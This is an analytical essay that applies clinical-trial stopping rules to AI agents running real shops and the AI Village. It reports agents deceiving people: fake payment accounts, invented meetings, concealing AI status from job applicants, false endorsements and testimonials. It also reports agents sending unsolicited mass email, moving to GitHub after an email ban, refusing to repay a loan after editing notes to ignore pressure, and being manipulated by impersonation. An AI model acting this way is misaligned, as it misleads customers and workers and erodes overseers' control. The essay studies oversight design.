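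The guideline treats stopping and restarting as separate decisions. Each stopping rule must state whether it ends dosing permanently or halts it temporarily. After a temporary halt, the trial can resume under the existing protocol only if a review finds that it meets conditions set in advance. Otherwise the sponsor needs a substantial amendment (a formal change to the protocol) that justifies continuing and explains the new dose and any extra monitoring. The Rennes protocol would have let the companies repeat a dose in a new group after that dose had triggered a suspension. The guideline forbids this and allows only a lower or intermediate dose.

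The guideline is less demanding about who should decide. The protocol must name the members of any decision-making group and their ties to the sponsor, but the sponsor only has to consider including independent experts.

### Why one or two events can be enough

Suppose a drug causes severe reactions in half of those who take it. If six people take it, there is an 89% chance that at least two will react severely, but only a 34% chance that at least four will. The Rennes threshold of four would therefore miss such a drug about two times in three, even if the reactions didn't have to be of the same kind.

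Now suppose the drug is harmless, but each of the eight volunteers has a 2% chance of becoming severely ill for some other reason. The chance of at least one case is about 15%, and the chance of at least two is about 1%. Waiting for a second severe case therefore avoids most false alarms.

Waiting for a second case is too dangerous when the reactions are serious. The second volunteer at Rennes had a serious reaction on Wednesday 13 January. If the rule had required two such reactions before stopping, staff could have continued dosing on Monday and Tuesday, and perhaps on Wednesday morning. A single case is also more informative than it was in CAST, because healthy adults rarely develop a neurological emergency in any given week.

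The main objection to such strict rules is that they can interrupt a trial over an unrelated illness. d'Autume and Duhamel accept that precautions make trials longer and more expensive, and that excessive ones could prevent researchers from finding the highest dose people can tolerate. These are better arguments against ending a trial than against pausing one. On Sunday evening there was a one in four chance that the man had been taking the placebo. Biotrial could have checked this before giving anyone another dose, and resumed the trial if he had been.

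### How far apart to start

A stopping rule can protect people only if the first harm is noticed before others are exposed. The European Medicines Agency therefore recommends that one person in each group take the drug first, alone or alongside one person on placebo. The researchers then observe them and review the data before dosing anyone else. Sponsors can depart from this if they give a scientific reason. At Rennes, only the first group, on 0.25 mg, had started this way, with a 24-hour wait before the others were dosed.

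A 24-hour gap would have been too short for the 50 mg group. If the man who died had started one day ahead of the others, they would already have taken four doses when he fell ill. The second and third volunteers had serious reactions a week after their first dose, so a safe gap would probably have needed to be at least that long. Almost any first volunteer would have given a warning, however, since five of the six people on the drug became ill. The guideline sets no standard interval, because the right one depends on how the drug behaves and how much is still uncertain.

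### Ten copies of an agent

The same reasoning applies to an agent that runs in several copies. Suppose a chain of bicycle shops plans to use ten copies, one per shop, working around the clock. Because of a mistake in their shared instructions, each copy promises repairs that its shop cannot deliver to three customers a day. Staff discover the first false promise 24 hours after the first copy starts and immediately pause every copy.

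| Starting schedule | Copies running when staff find out | Customers misled | Time to start all ten if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten together | 10 | 30 | None |
| One every six hours | 4 | 7 or 8 | 54 hours |
| One, then nine a day later | 1 | 3 | 1 day |
| One a day | 1 | 3 | 9 days |

Starting a copy every six hours reduces the harm, but three more are already running by the time the first one's harm is detected. To limit the harm to one copy, the gap between starts must be at least as long as the detection delay. Here, starting one copy and then the other nine a day later protects customers just as well as starting one a day, and takes far less time.

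That is only true of faults that all the copies share. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of going wrong on its first day, the first would probably run without trouble, but there would be a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine went wrong. Starting one copy a day is safer against rare faults, because staff can stop after the first failure.

One bad event is a strong reason to pause all ten copies because they share a model and instructions, whereas volunteers differ more and one may be unusually sensitive to a drug. The number of events that triggers a pause could also depend on their severity, as it does in the European thresholds. Sending a club's deposit to a fraudster could trigger a pause the first time, because the money may be gone for good, while a false promise that the shop can still correct might trigger one the second time.

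The shop should decide in advance what must happen before it restarts the agents. For example, staff might have to find and correct the faulty instruction and contact every customer who received a false promise. They would then restart one copy and wait a full day before adding the rest. If they could not find the cause, they would need approval from someone outside the team to restart, and they should not run the same set-up unchanged.

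## Shops run by AI agents in Project Vend and Andon Market

Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have run real shops much like these imaginary bicycle shops. The first customers were Anthropic's own employees, who knew that the shopkeeper was an AI. By April 2026, an agent was hiring staff and selling to anyone who walked in. The companies' published accounts contain no stopping rule, but they describe many occasions when something went wrong and people either stepped in or let the agent carry on.

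### A fridge in the lunchroom

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

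Claudius also had an email tool for writing to wholesalers, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. A foolish order therefore could not reach a real supplier, and almost everyone the shop could harm worked for one of the two companies running it.

Claudius's prompt included a starting balance, an instruction to make a profit, and a warning that the shop would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. The warning resembles a stopping rule, but it was only part of the agent's instructions, and Anthropic does not say what people would have done at $0. It also covered only the shop's own money, so a customer's payment could be misdirected without pushing the balance below $0.

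An agent may also fail to notice that it is near such a limit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* that the agents running vending machines mostly did not understand when they were close to bankruptcy, and that they "just kept buying stuff".

### What people did when Claudius went wrong

For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Anthropic does not say how long this lasted, who noticed or whether anyone lost money, and it reports no pause. Of the shop's failures, this one most justified a pause, at least for payments. Customers could not tell the false account from a real one, and a staff member could have posted the right details on Slack in a minute while the rest of the shop stayed open.

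On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. On the morning of 1 April, it offered to deliver customers' orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send several emails to the company's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, told staff the episode was an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal.

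Anthropic reports no pause here either, and it cannot fully explain why the episode began or how it ended. Letting the episode run did little harm because the customers knew that Claudius had no body. Anthropic warns that in an ordinary business such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and coworkers. Anyone who had stayed at home for the delivery would also have lost a morning.

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. The run continued, and Andon Labs later improved the agent's tools. There was little reason to stop, because the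 companies were losing their own money and learning from the experiment.

### An AI chief executive

In the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour arrived and that the number of items given away halved.

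Seymour also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. That implies more than 800 approvals and a refusal rate of about one in nine. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the high approval rate is not necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that refunds tripled and store credits doubled, because both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anyone tracking only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

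Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. If an agent drafts ten harmful offers, a supervisor that catches 80% of them lets two through. But if eight of the ten come from a mistake that both agents make, such as believing a customer who gives a false name, the supervisor misses all eight. Even if it catches 80% of the other two, an average of 8.4 harmful offers get through.

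People intervened to correct two of the agents' mistakes. In one case, an engineer asked Claudius to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. Seymour called the idea "brilliant" and drew up terms for 400 pounds, but cancelled the contract after another member of staff told the agents that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such deals. In the other case, a staff member persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour to the post.

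An AI supervisor can also overreact to minor problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, describes a chief executive agent whose human helpers were slow to respond while customers waited for refunds. After about half an hour, the agent was writing in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filling its notes with meaningless tasks. If it had been able to end the run, it might have closed the shop over a few late refunds.

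The same report describes oversight agents that work separately from the shop agents and report obvious misbehaviour to people in real time. To save money, they read only a short stretch of messages at once, so they often cannot tell whether a statement is true. For example, a monitor that cannot see the order book cannot check an agent's promise of Friday delivery. Andon Labs therefore also has a reasoning model read longer stretches of the record afterwards. This finds more misbehaviour, but by then customers have had time to act on what they were told.

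These results suggest that an AI supervisor should be able to pause an action but should not have the final say on whether it is safe. A needless pause wastes some time and can be lifted by a person, while a mistaken approval may cost a customer money. Seymour's approval allowed a bad deal to go ahead. A supervisor would also be more useful if it ran on a different model and could check the shop's records.

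Simple procedures worked better than the chief executive. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. The agents also couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to make each purchase. In one of Andon Labs' machines, someone copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to complete the last step, a safeguard that works even when every model involved has been fooled.

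### Reporters at the vending machine

When Anthropic's staff grew tired of tricking Claudius, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters try both set-ups in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An earlier Slashdot headline gave the loss as hundreds of dollars. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the free goods included snacks and a PlayStation 5.

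Anthropic had invited the reporters to attack the machine, so the loss was an accepted part of the test. If the same machine had been holding a cycling club's deposit, bankruptcy would have been very late to stop. A limit on free items, such as a pause after the third in a day, would have taken effect while the shop still had stock to sell and money for refunds.

A shop can also have a positive cash balance when it already owes far more than it can pay. One of Andon Labs' agents launched a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When a customer asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent told Andon Labs that filling the orders would cost about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It reported a balance of about $1,001, which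 it attributed to the same customer's "investment". A rule to stop the shop at a balance of $0 would not have stopped this unless promises to customers were counted as debts.

### A shop on Union Street

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff. Customers pick up a corded telephone, tell Luna what they want and pay on an iPad.

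Many more people were now exposed, and some did not know they were dealing with an AI. Luna interviewed about 20 job applicants with its camera off and did not tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants". The painter of the shop's mural believed at first that the client was human, and told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam".

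Luna also made false statements to NBC News. In a call before the opening, it told a reporter that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the brand. A few minutes later, it admitted by email that the shop does not sell tea. In another email, it claimed to have signed the lease, though a human had signed it. It also offered to visit an art supplier's studio, much as Claudius had offered to make deliveries.

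The employees' opinions of their manager vary. One told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Workers quoted in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People were closely involved throughout, although headlines described this as the first time an AI had fired a human. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but the employee kept arriving late. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

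Luna first suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the lab, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The decision seems ordinary. According to Slashdot's summary of a report by the local news site SFGate, the employee had also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its card. Petersson said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. But the review was a weak check, because the reviewers had already steered Luna towards the recommendation they were reviewing. Someone who had taken no part in the earlier exchange would have been better placed to judge whether a warning was enough.

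It was also unclear to outsiders who could fire employees. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, answers "technically yes" to whether Luna can. In practice, Luna could recommend a dismissal and the lab decided. A worker who wants to appeal needs to know who decides, and can't rely on the agent for that information.

### Is "illegal or unethical" a threshold?

Petersson said that Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. He did not think the dismissal was one, since the shop had stated its policy clearly. His remark shows that the lab has the authority to intervene and is willing to use it. It is less useful as a stopping threshold because it does not define what counts as unethical, who decides, or how quickly.

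| What Luna did | What the lab did, as reported |
|---|---|
| Described a tea order that did not exist | Switched to dealing with Luna only in writing |
| Claimed to have signed the lease | An employee explained that a human had to sign it |
| Did not tell job applicants that it was an AI | Asked Luna for its reasons |
| Hired a painter who thought the client was human | Nothing reported |
| Tightened phone rules after seeing an employee on camera using one | Petersson called it "dystopian"; no reversal reported |
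| Lost track of its attendance policy | Told Luna to find the policy and reassess the worker |

The lab intervened most firmly in the last case, where Luna had been too patient with an employee. Luna also withheld a fact from applicants because they might have acted differently had they known it, which can fairly be called deception. This is probably the strongest candidate for "unethical", yet the hiring went ahead.

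Luna's voice ran on a faster model that was easier to confuse, and the switch to writing addressed that weakness. But the switch protected the lab more than the public, since the SFGate reporter who visited in September still had to buy his drink by phone.

Others have judged the same events more harshly. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the false statements and the surveillance as direct harms to people's rights and working conditions. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view, and one can dispute whether a false remark about tea harms anyone's rights. But a team cannot use the line to decide when to stop if two readers can disagree about whether the same event crosses it.

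"Illegal" is somewhat better because courts and statutes define it, but someone still has to know the law. Both agents were ready to go ahead with the onion contract, which was illegal. Hiring is an obvious case for getting legal advice beforehand, especially in the European Union, where the AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk.

A usable rule would describe events that anyone could recognise in the log. For example, the lab could pause hiring if Luna interviews even one applicant without first disclosing that it is an AI. It could suspend Luna's use of the telephone if, within a week, Luna gives two customers false information about an order. The lab could keep "illegal or unethical" as a general ground for stopping the run for unforeseen reasons.

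### When misconduct is the result

Andon Labs puts agents into real businesses partly to see them misbehave. In its safety report, it lists deception and scamming customers among the behaviors it looks for, and says it aims to expose problems "before they can cause widespread harm". A rule that ended each run at the first lie would make this work almost impossible. If Anthropic had closed the lunchroom shop when Claudius mentioned Sarah, nobody would have seen the agent claim to be a person the next morning, or recover without help.

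Stopping at the first lie also gives a poor estimate of how often an agent lies. Suppose 1% of its messages are false, independently of one another, and the investigators stop at the first false one. If that is message number *n*, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/*n*. Some runs end after two or three messages and produce very high estimates, so the average estimate over many runs is about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. Early stopping also exaggerated the effect in CAST, but by much less.

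The objection is a good reason not to end a run at the first lie, but it does not justify leaving people deceived. Once an agent has sent a false message, investigators have a record of it. They learn nothing more about the lie by letting a customer send money to an invented account for another week. They can tell the customer the truth or block the payment, and keep the agent running.

Andon Labs has already blocked an agent's action while keeping a record of it, perhaps without thinking of this as a stopping rule. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked one of the lab's agents to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposing a licensing deal. Human reviewers blocked the email, but the lab could still print it in full in its safety report. The case of the $5 MacBooks is similar, because the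 lab learned that a copied profile could fool the agent even though no one bought a laptop.

Correcting people the agent has misinformed can also change the agent's behaviour. If a customer replies that staff have corrected the delivery date, the agent may become more careful because it knows people are checking. Intercepting its messages and sending back invented replies could also affect its behaviour if it discovers the deception. During its strange episode, Claudius discovered that parts of its set-up were not what the prompt had described, and Anthropic lists this as one possible cause of the episode. A team can reduce the difficulty by correcting people through a separate channel and recording the time of each correction, so that it can analyse the agent's behaviour before and after.

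Some studies examine how people rely on a false belief, for example whether they will work for a manager they do not know is an AI. Correcting the belief at once would end such a study. The deceived people are its subjects, however, so the investigators need to justify the deception before the study starts, preferably to an ethics board.

There is also a practical objection. Andon Labs says it can still check almost every customer conversation by hand, but not all of the agents' reasoning and tool use. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, makes the stronger claim that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." That may well prove true of large businesses run by agents, but it is a weaker argument about an experiment, because the organisers choose how many shops to open and how many messages an agent may send. If they cannot review the messages that could cost someone money, they can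 run fewer shops.

The lab also did not always respond firmly when an agent lied. When one agent, running on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, a co-founder warned it that the lab might replace its model or shut it down temporarily or permanently. The agent promised to stop using the tool and asked someone to order an Apple Watch. The report does not say that the lab carried out any of these threats, or what would have led it to do so.

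Andon Labs also has commercial reasons to keep its experiments going. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run their organisations. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company. That seems too harsh, given how much the lab has published about its agents' failures. But a lab that gains publicity from an agent's mistakes should not be the only judge of when those mistakes have gone too far. The inspectors at Rennes had the same concern about drug companies.

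### Who pays when the shop closes

Closing a shop can hurt the people a stopping rule is meant to protect. Employees may lose wages, customers may have paid for goods that have not arrived, and suppliers may be waiting for their money. Rent also continues after closing, which for Andon Market is $7,500 a month.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. They would still be paid if the lab paused Luna for two weeks. This makes it easier to stop the agent, since nobody has to weigh harm to customers against workers' wages. It also means that a bad decision by Luna about sales or staffing need not leave anyone without income.

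The guarantee covers employees only. Luna also used gig workers to build the shop, according to blooloop, and the muralist was an outside contractor. If the experiment were paused after they finished their work but before they were paid, they could go unpaid unless a human took over the bills. The lab's launch statement, quoted by blooloop, predicts that humans will be unable to stay in the loop and that such guarantees will become "intractable". Without guarantees, every pause would put wages at risk, and the pressure to keep a harmful agent running would grow. An organisation that lets an agent hire people should therefore set aside their pay before the run begins.

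Andon Market had an unplanned pause in June 2026, when two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks trying to order by email, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and their two mugs arrived broken. A shop that intends to pause its agent needs at least one person who can take payments, issue refunds and answer messages without it.

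Promises are harder to settle. After the $1 happy hour, the agent cancelled the orders. A customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 could not reasonably expect to receive it, but others may have ordered ordinary goods in good faith. A team that stops an agent should decide which promises it will keep at its own expense and which it will cancel with a refund. It needs enough money left to do this and to pay suppliers, so it can't wait until the shop's balance reaches $0. Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September, which was still enough for an orderly closure.

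Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, limits these debts in advance. Three AI models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that all 15 ended after 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Together the businesses lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

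The rules did not prevent misconduct. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, and Faisal does not mention a pause after either. GPT-6.2 Astra applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. But because of the 24-hour limit, no business should have owed more than a day's orders when the trial ended. If the agents had stopped selling a day before the end, they could have delivered or refunded every order before closing.

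## Unsolicited emails in the AI Village

In the AI Village, agents emailed charities, journalists and programmers who had no connection with the project, whereas most people who dealt with Claudius or Luna had chosen to use a shop or apply for a job. The agents tried to send about 300 emails in October and November 2025, and well over a hundred more in Christmas week before the organisers told them to stop. Hardly any of these emails did much harm on its own, so a rule triggered only by a serious incident would have let nearly all of them go out.

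### What the Village is

Sage, a US non-profit, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. The agents use models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has its own computer, internet access and a Google account for email, and they coordinate in a group chat. Every week or so, the organisers set an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. The public can watch live or replay earlier days.

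By December 2025, ten agents were running for four hours a day. A year later, the Village's agents run for eight hours a day, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, an agent profile on the website where Sage publishes the Village. The menu on another profile, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, lists 64 past and present agents, about 48 of which seem to be active.

The organisers had protected outsiders before the emails began. In September 2025 the agents designed a psychology experiment and recruited 39 people for it. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organisers stepped in to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

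### From charities to programmers

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Agents email more than 50 organisations about a tool for people in poverty |
| 29 October | Heifer International, a charity, declines; agents start citing it as an endorsement |
| 10–14 November | Agents send a second wave of emails, promoting a word puzzle |
| 21 November | The organisers publish an account of the false claims |
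| 22 December | The goal becomes "do random acts of kindness"; two agents send 35 thank-you emails |
| 25 December, 18:43 | An agent thanks the programmer Rob Pike |
| 25–26 December | Pike and two other programmers complain |
| 26 December, 18:00 | The organisers ban unsolicited email |
| 26 December, 18:37 | They extend the ban to GitHub, a site where programmers share code |

The agents built a web page that checks which benefits a person can claim and planned to promote it on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, so they emailed charities instead, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). After the charity Heifer refused, they sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines. One agent kept citing Heifer's supposed endorsement even though the refusal was in its own notes.

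The puzzle emails contained invented testimonials and a claim that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that most agents were accurate at first but gradually began making things up after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, all truthful.

It is unclear how many people received these messages. Tekofsky says the Claude agents invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen of about 300 emails reached anyone. But AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that all 60 emails to healthcare organisations arrived, along with 23 of 29 to technology and gaming contacts. A Claude model wrote that summary, which has a warning that it may contain errors, and an email that does not bounce may still reach nobody. Still, a team that cannot tell whether its agents reached 30 people or more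 than 80 cannot apply a threshold based on the number of people affected.

In December the goal itself encouraged volume, because the organisers asked for as many acts of kindness as possible. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another machine-written summary, reports 157 acts by Christmas Day, most of them apparently emails. Claude Opus 4.5 found some addresses by adding ".patch" to the web address of a programmer's code change, which reveals the programmer's email address even if their profile hides it. The only clearly warm reply the summary mentions came from the owner of a chair-caning business.

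Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, responded furiously on the social network Bluesky. His screenshot shows that the email was four hours old, so the agents had probably finished for the day. Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spam was not kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop."

The summary dates the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum to 18:10 on 25 December. The time must be wrong for van Rossum, because the agent did not email him until 18:28. An agent commented that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", which suggests that the agent found them on 26 December, just after the ban.

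### Why the ban came when it did

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the email to Pike from the Village's public logs. Willison, a programmer, argues that the organisers' November post missed the point by concentrating on the agents' errors. He considers mistakes inevitable and objects to the agents writing to strangers without a person reviewing the messages first.

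Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not "really grappled" with the problem. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. He said the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first wrote to charities. He also said the agents need email because the project tests whether they can do real tasks, such as organising an event.

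Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, mocks Binksmith's argument that watching agents pursue open-ended goals is valuable. Andon Labs makes a similar argument for its shops. This argument is a good reason to give agents email, but not to let them send messages that nobody has read. Reading 157 emails at two minutes each would have taken the organisers about five hours, roughly as long as they were asking the recipients to spend in total.

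Binksmith's explanation accounts for what happened in October better than what happened in December. By 21 November the organisers had published evidence that their agents were sending strangers false claims, but a month later they still began the kindness goal with no limit on email. Willison's objection also covers truthful messages. The email to Pike angered him even though it described his career accurately and disclosed that an AI had written it.

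### Three rules applied to the timeline

The estimates below assume that the organisers had adopted one of three rules before 28 October, and that each rule would have led to the lasting ban they eventually imposed. The estimates also use Tekofsky's figure of 300 attempts for the autumn and count all 157 acts of kindness as emails.

| Rule | When it takes effect | Emails already attempted | Emails prevented |
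|---|---|---:|---:|
| First false statement to an outsider, if someone reads every email the same day | 29 October at the latest | About 50 | About 400 |
| The same rule, if someone reads the emails only for the November post | By 21 November | About 300 | About 150 |
| Tenth unsolicited email | 28 October | 10 | About 450 |
| First complaint | 25 or 26 December | About 450 | Few or none |

How well the rule about false statements works depends almost entirely on how long it takes to detect them. Someone had to compare the claim about Heifer with Heifer's reply to see that it was false. The rule also doesn't cover unwanted messages that are true, so it might never have stopped the kindness emails even if the organisers had introduced it that week.

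Counting emails takes no judgement, so software can do it. But ten emails can be entirely reasonable, for example when an agent is asking venues about an event, so the tenth should lead to a pause and a review. One review might not be enough. If an agent starts inventing things after five to ten emails, a reviewer could read the first ten, find little wrong and let the agent continue. A review after every ten emails would catch the later inventions.

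The first-complaint rule would have changed almost nothing, because it is close to what the organisers did. Binksmith cited Pike's reaction as one reason for the ban.

### What complaints miss

Complaints are still useful because they take investigators no effort to collect and a recipient is the best judge of whether a thank-you note was welcome. The organisers had expected the notes to be welcome and learned otherwise from the complaints.

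However, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minded. About 157 emails led to three known complaints, a rate of roughly 2%. At that rate, 36 delivered emails would produce no complaints about half the time (0.98³⁶ ≈ 48%). The autumn emails could therefore have annoyed people as much as the December ones without anyone complaining. The December recipients also included famous programmers, whose complaints attract more attention than a charity worker's would.

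Some people cannot complain because they do not know what happened. Heifer's staff would have learned of their supposed endorsement only if another charity had mentioned it, and the charities that received the claim had no particular reason to doubt it.

A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. Abramov's complaint went to an agent, and he had to ask it to pass the message on. The email to Pike named the model and the project but gave no contact for a responsible person. Binksmith says in *How the AI Village works* that the agents often do not read incoming email. Putting an organiser's address in every message would be an easy improvement.

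Under the kindness goal, a lack of thanks could also have been a trigger for stopping. If one in five recipients would have been pleased enough to send thanks, the chance of getting none from 20 emails would have been only about 1%. The organisers could have let the agents send 20, waited several days for replies, and allowed more only if enough people had responded warmly. This rule would have taken account of people who disliked the emails but never wrote back.

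### Small harms in large numbers

Binksmith was probably right that the Christmas emails wasted little time: five hours spread over 157 people. But the Village now runs almost ten times as many agent-hours a day as it did then. At the same rate of emails per agent-hour, the agents would send about 1,500 messages in four days and take up 50 hours of strangers' time. Other projects may be writing to the same people, since agents looking for a person to thank tend to choose someone famous.

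A threshold based on the severity of each event would never take effect here, however many emails the agents sent. The organisers would need to limit either the total number of emails or the estimated total time recipients spend on them.

The experiment also caused harm other than lost time. Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic because the email bore the name of its model, although Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment. Heifer likewise had its name attached to a product it had declined to support.

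### Narrowing permissions instead of stopping

The organisers restricted what the agents could do instead of ending the run over the emails. The agents complied, and spent 26 December writing a guide to consent and building a form for people to ask for help. The restriction therefore protected strangers and gave the organisers something new to observe.

Within 37 minutes of being barred from sending email, the agents had started preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and Binksmith had to ban those as well. An unwanted code change can take up more of a volunteer's time than an unwanted thank-you note, because someone has to check it.

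Blocking the email accounts would not have solved the problem because, as Willison came to realise, an agent with a browser could open an account elsewhere. Instructions work better when they are specific. In a February 2026 post on Mark Carrigan's website, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) recommends that anyone setting up a similar project write "No unsolicited outreach" rather than "be respectful".

In April 2026 the organisers added a tool for requesting approval to contact strangers. A bug lost every request on the first day, and approvals were slow after that, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. Under the rule described in Binksmith's FAQ, published in June, an agent must submit the recipient and the text for approval before contacting real people or posting on sites meant for humans. The organisers approve the request only if the message should provide "substantial value"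 to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

This largely meets Willison's criticism, and it covers any channel that leads to a person. But it is still an instruction, since an agent whose request is refused is merely told not to proceed. It also exempts replies to people who contacted the agents first and contact with AIs outside the Village.

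Agents have made heavy use of their freedom to contact other AIs. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that most of the promotion for a charity appeal that spring was aimed at other AIs. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. The appeal raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. The organisers attribute the fall mainly to fewer people following the project, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed.

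Outside the agents' own sites, it is less clear whether they are contacting people or other AIs. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*, the Village's agents posted more than 20 public messages on outside software projects in March, when the goal was to meet other AI agents. People may well maintain those projects and have to read the messages.

### The play-money loan

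In summer 2026 the organisers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise its mana, the play money on the prediction market site Manifold. The agent started with 500 mana and borrowed 5,000 more through Claude Opus 4.5, which was in contact with Manifold users. On 5 August Opus 4.6 said it fully intended to repay the loan. Another agent with the same goal, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned down a loan from a spectator.

floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, gives a time-stamped account of what followed. On 6 August Opus 4.6 noted that the loan was due the next day and that it could not easily sell its bets. It had put money on the tennis player Jannik Sinner after wrongly concluding that he had won two Grand Slam titles. That afternoon Opus 4.5 asked three Manifold users to send money immediately. Someone then broke into Opus 4.6's account and took most of its available mana, which was later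 returned.

The lender and other users kept asking for repayment. GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, described their messages as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed its notes, instructing itself to ignore all pressure about the loan. On 7 August it refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount, and it bet against its own repayment.

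floomf2653 thinks the talk of a pressure campaign caused the refusal. The timing fits, but so does a simpler explanation, which the agent gave itself: repaying would contradict its goal of accumulating mana. Neither account reports that the organisers paused the agent or repaid the lender.

The approval rule probably did not apply, because Opus 4.5 was writing to people who had already contacted it. A rule about first contact does little to limit what an agent later asks for or promises. The organisers could have required approval for any loan, whoever proposed it. They could also have paused Opus 4.6's betting once it owed more than it could readily pay. Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in this position the day before the loan was due.

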